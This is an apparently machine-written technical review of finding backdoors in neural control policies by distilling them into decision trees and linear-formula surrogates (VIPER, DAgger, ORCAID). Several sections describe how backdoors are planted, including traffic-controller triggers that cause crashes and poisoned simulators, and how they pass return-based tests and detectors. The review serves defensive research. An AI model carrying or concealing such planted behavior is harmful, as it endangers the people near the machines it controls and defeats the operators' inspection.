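# Distilling Neural Control Policies into Interpretable Surrogates to Find Hidden Behavior

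## Background: neural controllers, backdoors and interpretable surrogates

A neural control policy is a neural network that operates a machine by turning the machine's current sensor readings into commands, such as how far to open a valve or how hard to brake. Engineers use such policies where good control is easier to learn by trial and error than to derive from equations. But the network's rule exists only as thousands of numerical weights, and a person can learn almost nothing from reading them about what the machine will do in a given situation.

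This opacity is a security problem because a network can contain a backdoor, which is behavior that someone planted and that appears only when the readings match a particular pattern, called the trigger. The rest of the time the controller works well. One way to look for a backdoor is to train a readable model, such as a decision tree (a flowchart of yes-or-no tests on the readings), to imitate the network, and then inspect that model. This method works only if the readable model reproduces the planted behavior, and it may not.

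### Learning to control in a simulator

Most neural controllers are trained with reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introduction to the field's key concepts, describes reinforcement learning as a loop between an agent and an environment. At every step, the agent receives an observation and picks an action, the environment changes, and a number called the reward indicates how good the new situation is. The agent's policy, or controller, is a function that takes the current state and returns an action. From here on, "state" means the vector of readings the policy receives at one time step.

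A rollout is one run of a policy in its environment or simulator. NVIDIA's *Key Terminology* also uses the word for the record of that run, which is the ordered list of states, actions and rewards. The return is the total reward the policy collects in a rollout. Many papers discount later rewards using a factor γ between 0 and 1, so the return becomes r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + ….

Training usually takes place in a simulator, since a half-trained controller could damage real equipment. The network starts with arbitrary weights and acts badly. The simulator computes the result of each action, and the learning algorithm shifts the weights toward actions that lead to a higher return. After enough rollouts, the policy is good at the task. This process doesn't produce an explanation of the policy, and the return reflects only the states that the rollouts visited, so two policies that differ only in states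 no rollout reached will earn the same return.

Some learned controllers have been used outside simulation. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (2024) describes those used in a highway test with 100 automated vehicles, the largest test of traffic-smoothing cars up to 2023. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents a controller for a stretch of I-24 near Nashville, trained on recordings of real traffic. It reduced fuel use by more than 15% in numerical tests with heavy stop-and-go waves. In the chemical industry, Yokogawa (2023) announced that an ENEOS Materials plant would formally adopt a reinforcement-learning controller that had run a distillation column for almost a year. Judging by its name, the algorithm is a kernel method and not a neural network, so the adoption is evidence that plants will accept learned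 control, but not yet evidence that neural policies run them.

### Why an operator may hold a controller it cannot read

Training a good policy takes computing power and expertise that many users lack. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, point out that such users depend on policies from large companies or governments, and inherit whatever defects come with them. Other operators may get a learned component without having sought one. According to CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US cybersecurity agency wrote with partners in six other countries, some industrial devices now arrive with AI built in. The guidance lists lack of explainability among the risks, because it makes errors hard to diagnose and systems hard to audit.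 It tells operators to demand details of the AI features from the vendor, and notice if the vendor learns that the AI can act wrongly. Those are sensible contract terms, but they do little against a backdoor the vendor does not know about. (For local controllers, CISA mostly has small predictive models in mind, for tasks like spotting anomalies. A neural policy in direct charge of a plant is still the unusual case.)

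In the scenario Vyas and colleagues assume, the operator has the network's architecture and weights and a clean copy of the environment. The operator does not know whether a trigger exists or what it would look like, and lacks the resources to retrain the network. Any backdoor would be in weights the operator can inspect, but it would be hard to find by reading them, because even a modest policy network with two hidden layers of 256 units has 65,536 weights between those two layers alone.

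### Backdoors and the Stop-and-Go controller

*BehaviorGuard* (2026), a paper on defending learned policies, defines a backdoored policy as one that mimics a clean policy on ordinary inputs but switches to behavior chosen by an attacker when a trigger is present. Researchers first studied backdoors in image classifiers. In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) were, by their account, the first to extend this work to deep reinforcement learning. Their backdoored policies played Atari games as well as normal ones until the trigger appeared. They said an attacker could plant a backdoor if a client outsourced training to a dishonest provider, or if the client trained its own policy in an environment that someone else had tampered with.

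"Mimics a clean policy" can refer to returns or to actions. Kiourti and colleagues compare returns, so the backdoored policy should earn about what a clean one earns. Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020), in *Stop-and-Go*, compare actions. Their definition depends on the trigger region, the set of states in which the backdoor acts. Outside this region, the backdoored network's output must be within a small tolerance of the clean network's with high probability. Inside it, the output must almost always be close to the one the attacker wants. Comparing actions is more useful here because a readable copy also has to match the network state by state.

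The *Stop-and-Go* controller is an early example of a backdoored controller triggered by physical sensor values, and still one of the clearest. Its task comes from traffic research, where human drivers on a ring road fall into waves of braking and accelerating without any outside cause, and a single well-controlled car can smooth the waves out. Wang and colleagues simulated 21 vehicles on a 230-metre ring and trained a policy for one automated car, which removed the waves in about 50 seconds. They then produced backdoored versions triggered by a combination of the car's own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them.

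| Planted effect | Own speed | Speed of car ahead | Gap | Clean controller | Backdoored controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congestion | about 3.94 m/s | about 3.35 m/s | about 12.31 m | accelerates slightly | brakes hard, and the waves return |
| Crash | about 4.02 m/s | about 1.99 m/s | about 2.36 m | brakes | accelerates into the car ahead |

None of these numbers is unusual by itself, and the driver of the car ahead can produce the combination by slowing down at the right moment. When the researchers did this in 20 simulated runs with different starting conditions, the automated car crashed in all 20. Without the trigger, the crash version earned an average return of 468.2, compared with 469.2 for the clean controller, so an acceptance test based on return would have passed the crash version.

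Wang and colleagues also tried two detection methods from image classification, which look inside the network for a statistical gap between triggered and ordinary inputs. Neither method found a gap, even though both were given the trigger samples, which an operator would not have.

The recorded crashes also matter for copying, because they suggest that a trigger region in a real network probably has blurred edges, with the planted action fading as the readings move away from the center. In a two-lane version, the trigger was centered on speeds of 4.49 and 2.37 m/s and a gap of 2.56 m, with a planted acceleration of 0.69 m/s². The crash happened at speeds of 3.80 and 1.81 m/s and a gap of 2.08 m, where the car accelerated at only 0.09 m/s². It still hit the car ahead because it was accelerating where the clean controller would have braked.

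### A backdoor from an untrusted simulator

In *Stop-and-Go*, the attacker has access to the network and retrains it. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that an operator who trains its own network is still vulnerable if the simulator comes from someone else. The attacker supplies only the simulator, and neither sees nor changes the rewards, which the victim computes separately.

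Policies trained in the altered simulator took the attacker's chosen action in 92% to 99% of triggered states across three standard simulated control tasks. Without the trigger, their returns stayed close to those of clean policies. They scored 1,628 against 1,736 on one task and slightly above the clean figure on the other two, well within the spread between training runs. The researchers then moved policies onto real robots. A Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot, normally crossed an intersection without touching another robot, but with the trigger in view it accelerated and crashed. A Fetch robot carrying a ball to a table turned sharply left, crashed and dropped the ball. These hardware runs show that the behavior can carry over from simulation to real robots, but they don't measure how often it does.

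Another laboratory has reported a similar result on a robot. In *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) used small printed patches to trigger a backdoor on a physical TurtleBot3, while the robot's laser and motion readings varied outside the attacker's control. The robot otherwise did its normal task. As an immediate precaution, Rathbun and colleagues recommend simulators whose code the user can inspect, though they add that inspection is not infallible.

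Their triggers lie outside the normal states by definition. In the three standard tasks, the trigger was an extra flag at the end of the state vector, with no physical counterpart. The traffic trigger is harder to deal with because it consists of readings that a working sensor could report on any day.

### Triggers that are valid but rare

Ashcraft and Karra (2021), in *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers*, introduced the term "in-distribution trigger" for a pattern that falls within the set of observations an environment can produce. They call a pattern outside that set, such as a recolored pixel in a corner of the screen, a simple trigger. Their example of an in-distribution trigger is a ball game in which the ball's speed, direction and location all match preset values at once. In a grid world where the agent must avoid lava, they tested a trigger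 made of lava squares in the shape of a cross or a T. The agent reached its goal in 97 of 100 episodes without the pattern, and walked into the lava in 94 of 100 episodes with it. They expected such triggers to be harder to find because detection methods tend to look for anomalies, and no single observation is anomalous.

Vyas and colleagues add to the definition that the conditions are "exceedingly rare" in natural operation but that someone can bring them about on purpose. They tested a published defence that strips from each observation whatever does not fit the patterns of clean data. In the game Breakout, it removed a conspicuous white square from the screen but did not correct a missing tile, and the backdoor worked as before. They had more success with a classifier that monitors the network's internal activity. It flagged up to 92% of triggered episodes in the lava world, with 3% false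 alarms. Such a classifier raises an alarm only after the trigger has appeared, whereas a readable copy of the policy might show an operator beforehand which readings could trigger the backdoor.

The term "in-distribution" can be misleading because it means only that the trigger is a possible state, which may still almost never occur. The operating distribution describes how often each state occurs in ordinary operation, and a well-chosen trigger region has almost no probability under it.

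### Surrogates, distillation and fidelity

A surrogate is a readable model built to imitate the network. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) lists trees, programs, logical formulas and linear maps as the usual forms. It cites user studies in which people found decision trees easier to interpret than linear maps or neural networks. Distillation means recording the action the network returns for each of many states and fitting the surrogate to those pairs. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026), for example, turns policy networks into trees and then prunes them in stages, so that a reader can see which branches are removed and whether performance changes.

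Fidelity measures how closely the surrogate's actions match the network's over a stated set of states. For a valve that is either open or closed, it is the share of those states in which the two agree. For a continuous command such as acceleration, it is some measure of the average difference. The probe distribution describes how the states for this comparison are chosen. It may follow ordinary operation or be quite different, and a fidelity figure means little without it. Fidelity is distinct from return, because a surrogate can collect as much reward as the network while acting differently in some states.

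### The tank

In an invented example that illustrates these terms, a neural network controls the outlet valve of a tank. It receives readings of level, inflow, temperature and pump power, each scaled from 0 to 1, and either opens the valve or keeps it closed.

- **Normal rule:** open the valve when level exceeds 0.5, and otherwise keep it closed.
- **Backdoor:** keep the valve closed when level is 0.60–0.65, inflow is 0.30–0.35 and temperature is 0.80–0.85, all at the same time.

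When the level is 0.62, the inflow 0.33 and the temperature 0.82, the valve stays shut although the tank should be draining. If the temperature were 0.78 instead, the valve would open. Neither rule depends on pump power. The damage is modest because the level keeps rising and the valve opens once the level passes 0.65, but until then hot liquid stays in the tank.

Each of the three readings is unremarkable on its own, and the trigger region is a box that fills one part in 8,000 of the space of possible readings. The normal rule takes one comparison, and the backdoor takes six more, an upper and a lower bound for each reading. Suppose an operator receives this network, distills it into a decision tree and finds "open if level exceeds 0.5" at the top. The tree may or may not contain the six backdoor comparisons further down.

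## Distilling a policy into a decision tree

Distilling the tank network into a tree requires deciding how to fit the tree and which states to record. Fitting the tree is routine, but choosing the states is harder, and the main methods differ mostly in how they choose them. The tank network in this section has no backdoor, so the correct tree is obvious in advance. It has one test on the level and two leaves.

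### Growing the tree

Nearly all of this work grows trees with CART (classification and regression trees), a method from 1984. CART starts with all the recorded pairs in one group. It tries every combination of reading and threshold, splits the group using the one that best separates the actions, then repeats this on each new group. A group becomes a leaf when all its states share one action or when the tree reaches a size limit, and the leaf returns the group's most common action.

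Gini impurity is the usual measure of how mixed a group is. It is defined as G = 1 − Σ pₖ², where pₖ is the share of the group's states with action k. Impurity is 0 for a group with only one action and 0.5 for an even mix of two. CART picks the split that gives the two new groups the lowest average impurity, weighted by their sizes.

Suppose the clean tank network runs for 1,000 time steps and opens the valve in 600 of them. The impurity at the start is 1 − 0.6² − 0.4² = 0.48. Three of the many possible first splits might look like this:

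| Split | Below the threshold (open / closed) | Above the threshold (open / closed) | Average impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level at 0.5 | 0 / 400 | 600 / 0 | 0 |
| Inflow at 0.5 | 250 / 250 | 350 / 150 | 0.46 |
| Pump power at 0.5 | 300 / 200 | 300 / 200 | 0.48 |

Inflow helps a little because high inflow tends to go with a high level, but pump power doesn't help. The split on level leaves nothing to separate, so the tree is complete after one test.

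Its threshold will probably not be exactly 0.5, because CART fits it using only the recorded states. Standard software puts the threshold halfway between the nearest readings on either side of the switch. If the highest level with a closed valve was 0.497 and the lowest with an open valve was 0.505, the threshold is 0.501, and the tree keeps the valve closed between 0.500 and 0.501, where the network opens it.

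Real networks rarely produce a tree this simple. The switching point might move from a level of 0.51 when inflow is low to 0.49 when inflow is high. Each test in an ordinary tree uses one reading, so the tree can only approximate this sloping boundary with a staircase of small splits. An oblique tree, whose tests use weighted sums of readings, could represent the boundary with one test. However, user studies cited in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* found ordinary trees easier to understand.

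For a continuous command such as acceleration, CART chooses splits that reduce the spread of the recorded values, and each leaf returns an average. (Some trees have a linear formula in each leaf instead.)

### Why the network's own rollouts are not enough

The simplest way to choose states is to record the ones the network visits, which is called behavior cloning. Its weakness is that the surrogate's actions, unlike an ordinary classifier's predictions, affect which states it meets next. One wrong action can lead to a state the network never visited, where the surrogate has no data and is likely to make another mistake and drift further away.

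*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) bounds how bad this can get. Suppose each time step incurs a penalty between 0 and 1, and the surrogate's action differs from the network's with probability ε in the states the network visits. Over T steps, the surrogate's total penalty can exceed the network's by up to T²ε, because the first mistake can happen at any of the T steps, with probability at most ε each time, and every later step may then go wrong too. For a run of 1,000 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, T²ε is 1,000, the highest total penalty possible, so 99.9% fidelity on the network's own states guarantees nothing about the surrogate's performance.

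They saw this drift in a racing game with a track floating in space. A person steered the kart, and a simple linear controller learned from the recordings. Adding more laps didn't reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly alike and the controller learned little from them about recovering from mistakes. The same thing happened in Super Mario Bros., where a planning program served as the expert. The program always jumped well before an obstacle, so the learned controller often got stuck against one.

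### DAgger: labeling the states the tree reaches

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It collects states from the surrogate's rollouts but takes the correct actions from the expert. With a network as the expert and a tree as the surrogate, the steps are:

1. Run the network and record the states and its actions.
2. Fit a tree to all the pairs recorded so far.
3. Run the tree and record the states it reaches.
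4. Query the network for its action in each of those states, and add the new pairs to the data.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a set number of rounds, then keep the tree that does best in validation.

Step 4 is slow when the expert is a person, but a network can label new states very quickly. Step 3 requires a simulator or some other safe place to run the tree, so an operator who has only logs of past operation can't use DAgger.

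In the tank, one extra round would improve the threshold. The tree opens the valve above 0.501 and closes it below, so the level tends to hover there, and many of the new states are close to the true switching point. If they include one at 0.4998 labeled "closed" and one at 0.5004 labeled "open", the threshold moves to their midpoint, 0.5001.

DAgger also has a better worst case. The extra loss is at most about uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the states the surrogate itself visits, and u is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the network takes over right afterwards. If the network can recover within a few steps, u is small and the bound grows in proportion to T. If a single mistake can ruin the run, u may be as large as T, and the bound is no better than the one for cloning.

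In the kart game, DAgger produced a controller that never fell off the track after 15 rounds of one lap each. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* compares about 40,000 distilled policies, including trees, linear policies and small networks. It finds that cloning is clearly worse than DAgger on both classic control tasks and simulated robots. On the classic tasks, the distilled policies almost always matched the original network's return. On the robots and on Atari games, they fell short of that return on average, even with the best method.

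### VIPER: weighting states by what a mistake would cost

DAgger treats all wrong actions as equally bad, but in many states the choice of action hardly matters. A tree of limited size will do better if its splits are used for the states where mistakes greatly reduce future reward. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, an algorithm based on this idea.

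VIPER uses two quantities that many reinforcement-learning methods already estimate. Q(s,a) is the expected return if the machine takes action a in state s and the network controls it from then on. V(s) is the expected return if the network chooses the first action too. The weight of a state is

w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s,a),

which is the return that the worst available action would lose. In the tank, the weight is small at a level of 0.52, where one more step with the valve closed makes little difference, and large at 0.97, where the tank may overflow.

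The full algorithm is:

1. Start with an empty dataset, and use the network as the first policy.
2. Run M rollouts with the current policy, which is the network in the first round and the latest tree after that.
3. Label every visited state with the network's action, and add the pairs to the dataset.
4. Draw a new training set from the whole dataset, picking each pair with probability proportional to w(s).
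5. Grow a tree on that training set with CART.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until there are N trees, and return the one that performs best in validation.

The resampling in step 4 applies the weights, so CART needs no changes. A state with 80 times the weight of another appears about 80 times as often in the training set.

Bastani and colleagues use an artificial task to show why counting errors can mislead. An agent moves along a row of states for at most T steps. The best policy goes left and steps down just before the end, which earns a reward of T. A policy that always goes left differs from the best policy in only one state but earns 0. A policy that always goes right differs almost everywhere, yet earns a reward less than 1 below T. Counting errors favors the always-left policy, while VIPER's weighted loss favors the always-right policy.

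That preference is right if the tree will replace the network. It is a problem for someone using the tree to inspect the network, because the example also shows that a surrogate can earn nearly the network's return while acting differently in almost every state.

Some training algorithms, including the commonly used PPO, produce networks without a Q-function. For these networks, Bastani and colleagues set Q(s,a) = log π(a|s), the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to action a. The formula comes from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which a policy picks each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its Q-value. *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2021) gives the matching value function, V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,a). Because the action probabilities sum to 1, V is 0 with the substitute Q, and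 the weight is minus the logarithm of the smallest action probability. A state where the least likely action has a probability of 0.001 gets a weight of 6.9, and one where it has a probability of 0.3 gets 1.2.

This substitute measures the network's confidence, not how harmful a mistake would be. The two rise together only if training made the network more decisive where mistakes do more harm, which is plausible but not certain. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) instead uses the gap between the network's two highest action scores as the weight, and warns that its "VIPER" is therefore not a literal reproduction. Results reported under the name VIPER may come from somewhat different algorithms.

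### What the return guarantee requires

Bastani and colleagues prove a bound for Q-DAgger, the general method from which they derive VIPER. Write J for a policy's expected cost, which is its return with the sign reversed. After N rounds, with probability at least 1 − δ, at least one of the N surrogates satisfies

J(surrogate) ≤ J(network) + T·ε_N + Õ(1).

Here ε_N is the average weighted error of the best surrogate of the chosen type, over the states visited in all rounds. The last term stays roughly constant as T grows. The factor u from DAgger's bound is absent because the weights already account for how much a mistake reduces the return. If a surrogate of that type can match the network in the states where mistakes reduce the return most, its return will be close to the network's even if it makes errors elsewhere.

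The theorem requires N to be on the order of ℓ²T² log(1/δ), where ℓ is the largest loss a single state can contribute. For a 200-step task in which one mistake can lose a return of 200, that is more than a billion rounds, ignoring constant factors. Bastani and colleagues used 80 for Pong. The theorem also assumes that V and Q are known, but in practice they are usually estimates. Finally, the loss must be convex in the surrogate's parameters (roughly, bowl-shaped, with no false minima) so that a "no-regret" learning method exists. The average loss of such a method over the rounds approaches that of the best fixed surrogate.

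Decision trees don't meet the convexity condition, and Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that no learning method for trees offers the guarantee DAgger needs. VIPER runs CART on the accumulated data in every round, which they call a heuristic. So the theorem covers Q-DAgger with a suitable type of surrogate, but not the trees VIPER produces.

CART adds a further gap because it chooses splits greedily and can miss a good tree that exists. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (Vos and Verwer, 2023) includes a task in which the right action depends on whether exactly one of two readings is high. Any first split leaves both halves about evenly mixed, so a greedy method has no basis for choosing one. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an optimal one scores 1, VIPER's trees scored 0.34 with at most three tests on any path, while another method found trees within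 that limit that scored 1.00.

The missing guarantee is not a serious practical problem for return, which an operator can measure by running the finished tree. But both the theorem and this measurement provide little information about states that the rollouts rarely reach.

### How large the trees get

Bastani and colleagues' 2018 results are still a common reference point. They used three tasks, which were Atari Pong, played from seven readings of the ball and paddle instead of from the screen; cart-pole, in which a cart moves to keep a pole upright; and half-cheetah, a simulated running robot.

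| Task and method | Nodes in the tree | Tree's return | Network's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, VIPER | 769 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Pong, DAgger | 7,967 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Cart-pole, VIPER | 3 | 200.0 | 200.0 |
| Half-cheetah, regression tree | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

These counts include both tests and leaves, so the cart-pole tree has one test and two leaves, like the tank tree. The 769-node Pong tree has 385 leaves, and an engineer could read all of them, though slowly. The half-cheetah tree has 4,879 leaves, and I doubt anyone could keep track of so many rules.

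To score 20 out of 21 on Pong, VIPER needed a tree with 127 nodes and DAgger needed one with 3,459. Gaining the last point required a VIPER tree six times larger, so much of the detail in a network's behavior has little effect on its return.

The more recent *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* limits trees to 1,024 leaves. The tree earned 488 to the network's 500 on cart-pole, 5,023 to 8,898 on half-cheetah, and 1,815 to 3,917 on a simulated two-legged walker. The paper suggests that the leaf limit probably caused the shortfall. That fits the 2018 result, where a tree with almost five times as many leaves came close to its network, although that network was also much weaker.

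On a moon-landing task, the tree earned a return of 233, while the network it was distilled from earned 149. The tree is therefore not a faithful copy of the network, although its higher return would be welcome in a controller.

The most successful pruning method in the same paper counts how often the policy visits each node, removes the least-visited nodes first, and accepts a cut only if the return stays high enough. On a version of the landing task with continuous commands, this reduced a tree from 1,024 leaves to 32. The average return fell from 236.5 to 206.4, a small drop compared with the spread between runs. The 32-leaf tree is far easier to read, but removing the least-visited nodes first is a poor choice when looking for rare behavior, because it can remove the nodes that represent that behavior.

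### Later methods

Li and colleagues choose the tree's splits to maximize the total advantage of its actions, whereas VIPER's splits depend only on whether the tree's actions match the network's. The advantage of an action, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), is the return gained or lost by taking that action instead of following the network. This objective works well only for large trees, so a second version adds a penalty for each state in which the tree and the network choose different actions.

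Li and colleagues' method learns only from the network's rollouts. In Pong, with tree size limited to 80, it scored about as well as standard VIPER (21.0), while VIPER restricted to the same kind of data scored −7.6. The states their method's trees visited were also distributed more like the network's, with a discrepancy of 0.087 compared with 0.345 for VIPER, where 0 means identical distributions. Li and colleagues argue that DAgger's added states can distort a tree, because the network might never reach some of them. But those states could help someone looking for a backdoor, because a trigger may lie outside the states the network usually visits.

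*MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extends VIPER to teams of controllers. The paper's simpler method, IVIPER, distills one network at a time while the others keep running as networks. MAVIPER grows all the trees together, one level at a time, and predicts what the other trees will do. In a task where two defenders had to cover two targets, the MAVIPER trees mostly divided the targets between them, while both IVIPER trees concentrated on the same one. With up to six tests on any path, replacing a single network with its MAVIPER tree kept more than 75% of the original performance in all three environments. But MAVIPER discards recorded states in which too few of the trees match their networks, which are exactly the states an inspector would want to see.

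Vos and Verwer maximize the tree's return directly instead of using imitation. They express the search for the best small tree as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. With at most eight leaves and two hours of computing, their trees did at least as well as VIPER's on 11 of 13 tasks, and the solver proved seven of the trees optimal for their size.

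One of their grid-world tasks shows a weakness of copying. An agent had to cross a 12-by-12 frozen lake without falling into holes. VIPER, which copies the optimal policy, scored 0.19, while optimizing the tree directly scored 0.68. The optimal policy often went through the right side of the grid, so VIPER's tree used some of its leaves for that area. But the small tree could not follow the route well enough to get there, and it had too few leaves left to avoid the holes on the left.

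This kind of optimization needs a complete list of states and transition probabilities, which limits it to small problems. *SPOT* (Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues, 2025) breaks the search into smaller steps and tests this approach on tasks with up to 7,958 states. Starting from a solution found by the earlier method, it raised the score on one task from 0.05 to 0.64, but on most of the others the score rose only slightly or fell.

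SYMPOL, from *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024), does not need such a list because it trains a tree with PPO, much as one would train a network. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) reports that SYMPOL is consistently among the best readable models on control tasks, and that it loses nothing in conversion because training optimizes the tree itself.

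Both approaches suit an engineer who wants a readable controller to deploy. They can't reveal a backdoor in an existing network, because they never query that network. An optimal tree for the tank would be the same whether or not the operator's network contained a backdoor.

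## Distilling a policy into programs and piecewise-linear laws

The tank's valve is either open or closed, which suits a tree that returns one fixed action per leaf. A throttle, heater or motor can take any command within a range, which such a tree can only approximate in small steps. Surrogates for these machines therefore often use linear formulas, either one in each leaf of a tree or several joined by if-statements in a short program. These surrogates can be much shorter than ordinary trees, but some cannot represent a backdoor, however much data the operator collects.

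### The cost of fixed actions

Suppose the tank has a valve that can open partway, and the network opens it by 2 × (level − 0.5) once the level exceeds 0.5. Each leaf returns one opening for all the levels it covers. Between levels 0.70 and 0.71, the network's openings range from 0.40 to 0.42, so a leaf that returns 0.41 is off by up to 0.01. Covering levels from 0.5 to 1 with the same accuracy takes 50 leaves. If the opening also depends on inflow, as in (level − 0.5) + 0.5 × inflow, a regular grid needs 50 bands for each variable, or 2,500 leaves, to be as accurate, while a single linear formula reproduces either rule exactly.

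Steps in the command can also ruin the control. Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026), in *ORCAID*, distilled a network that balances two poles, one on top of the other, on a moving cart. An ordinary tree achieved 5% of the network's return, and raising the limit on tests per path from 8 to 20 didn't help. The researchers suggest that even small deviations in the command upset the balance. Their surrogate, which has linear formulas in its leaves, achieved 103%.

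### Trees with a linear formula in each leaf

Statisticians call these model-based trees. Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation*, compared four ways of growing them. All four start with one group of recorded states, fit a linear formula to the network's outputs, split the group, and repeat the process on each part. They differ in how they choose the split:

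- SLIM tries every reading and threshold, fits a formula on each side, and keeps the split with the smallest squared error.
- MOB and CTree test whether the formula's coefficients change along each reading. They pick the reading with the strongest evidence of a change, and only then look for a threshold.
- GUIDE checks whether the formula's errors are mostly positive for some values of a reading and mostly negative for others.

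According to earlier work that Herbinger and colleagues cite, MOB is better at detecting abrupt changes and CTree at detecting smooth ones. A planted action with a sharp boundary should therefore suit MOB, if the recorded states include that action. But all four methods have a stopping rule, which may prevent a split that corrects only a few states. SLIM and GUIDE, as implemented for the comparison, split a group only if the error falls by a set fraction, while MOB and CTree require a statistically significant change.

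Fidelity in this comparison is R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the surrogate's squared error to the squared error of always predicting the network's average output. A perfect copy scores 1. Herbinger and colleagues also measure stability by growing trees on slightly different data and counting how often two trees agree on whether a pair of states belongs in the same leaf. Stability matters to an inspector because a suspicious rule is weaker evidence of hidden behavior if it disappears when the data change slightly.

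Linear model U-trees apply the same idea to the network's Q-values. In *On the Performance and Robustness of Linear Model U-Trees in Mimic Learning*, Green and Sheppard grew one tree for each action. Each leaf has a linear formula that predicts the action's Q-value, and the surrogate takes the action with the highest prediction. Pruning the finished trees against fresh data either brought their predictions closer to the network's or made little difference. The surrogates also usually performed better at the task when the network was robust to noisy readings.

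Green and Sheppard's method splits a leaf only if it contains at least 20 recorded states per weight, because the formulas fit poorly on less data. The tank has four readings, so each formula has five weights and the minimum is 100 states. The tree could therefore isolate a small trigger region only if the last leaf it had to split, which would contain the trigger and some of its surroundings, held at least 100 states.

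### ORCAID step by step

ORCAID, published in July 2026, combines linear formulas with oblique splits. Its steps are:

1. Run the network and record between 1,000 and 100,000 states, with each reading scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
2. Group the states into clusters and replace each cluster with its center. Rollouts spend much more time in some areas than in others, and this step stops the crowded areas from dominating the fit. The number of clusters ranges from 4 for the simplest task to 6,000 for the half-cheetah.
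3. Pick centers at random, add Gaussian noise to their continuous readings, and query the network at the resulting states. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.15 in five of the nine tasks, and as little as 0.01 in the others.
4. Look for a split of the form w·x ≤ b, where x is the state, w a list of weights and b a threshold. The score of a split is the mean squared error that remains after fitting a linear regression on each side. ORCAID first compresses the readings to the directions in which they vary most, then tries many random cuts through the sampled states. If the best cut isn't accurate enough, an evolutionary search adjusts its weights.
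5. Repeat step 4 on each side until a linear regression fits well enough, too few states remain, or the tree reaches its depth limit. Every leaf has one regression per command, so a robot with six motors has six formulas in each leaf.
6. Remove a reading from a formula if its coefficient is close to zero or if the error barely rises without it.
7. Merge neighboring leaves if one formula fits both about as well, and simplify the conditions that describe the merged region.
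8. Run the surrogate, as in DAgger, and keep the states where its command is far from the network's. Cluster and resample these states, add them to the data and refit. Stop when the return no longer improves or no large differences remain.

One surrogate for the pendulum task, in which a motor has to swing a pendulum upright, had only four rules. One of them sets the torque to 6.07 − 4.94x − 4.66y when 0.24y + 0.97v ≥ 0.60 and 0.19x + 0.41y + 0.89v ≥ 0.87. Here x and y give the pendulum's position and v its angular velocity, all scaled. An ordinary tree for the same task had more than 200 lines. Its individual tests were easier to understand, but there were too many of them for a reader to understand the policy as a whole.

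The table compares ORCAID with ordinary trees, both trained with DAgger. Return is given as a percentage of the network's return. Error is the mean squared difference between the surrogate's commands and the network's on test states, adjusted for the range of the command and given in thousandths. Size is the number of coefficients and conditions a reader would have to read.

| Task | ORCAID return | ORCAID error | ORCAID size | Tree return | Tree error | Tree size |
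|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 98 | 17 | 24 | 99 | 20 | 185 |
| Pendulum | 92 | 24 | 59 | 93 | 37 | 1,625 |
| Lunar lander | 90 | 71 | 316 | 39 | 102 | 4,099 |
| Inverted pendulum | 84 | 15 | 19 | 85 | 7 | 848 |
| Inverted double pendulum | 103 | 12 | 146 | 5 | 42 | 4,147 |
| Reacher | 80 | 3 | 457 | 56 | 7 | 3,328 |
| Swimmer | 90 | 59 | 62 | 95 | 58 | 2,384 |
| Hopper | 89 | 51 | 720 | 17 | 56 | 4,238 |
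| Half-cheetah | 78 | 51 | 3,215 | 47 | 72 | 6,032 |

On four tasks the two surrogates earn similar returns, but ORCAID's is between 8 and 45 times smaller. On the other five, ORCAID's earns far more. The linear formulas account for part of ORCAID's advantage. When Lopez-Miguel and colleagues replaced them with fixed actions in the pendulum surrogate, its return fell from 92% to 78% and its size rose from 59 to 67.

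ORCAID's fidelity results are weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Cubist, an older method whose rules combine tests on single readings with linear formulas, had a lower test error on seven of the nine tasks, though its models were larger on all nine, sometimes ten or more times larger. A small model suits an engineer who wants an overview of the policy, but an inspector looking for a hidden rule might prefer Cubist's closer copy.

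Even the better copies are approximate. On the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, ORCAID earned 89% of the network's return with a root-mean-square error of more than a tenth of the command's range. The network and its copy therefore often give different commands in ordinary states, so a difference is weak evidence of planted behavior. A reader can manage 59 numbers but not 3,215. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues' other evidence on readability comes from six language models that rated the surrogates, and they leave a study with people for later.

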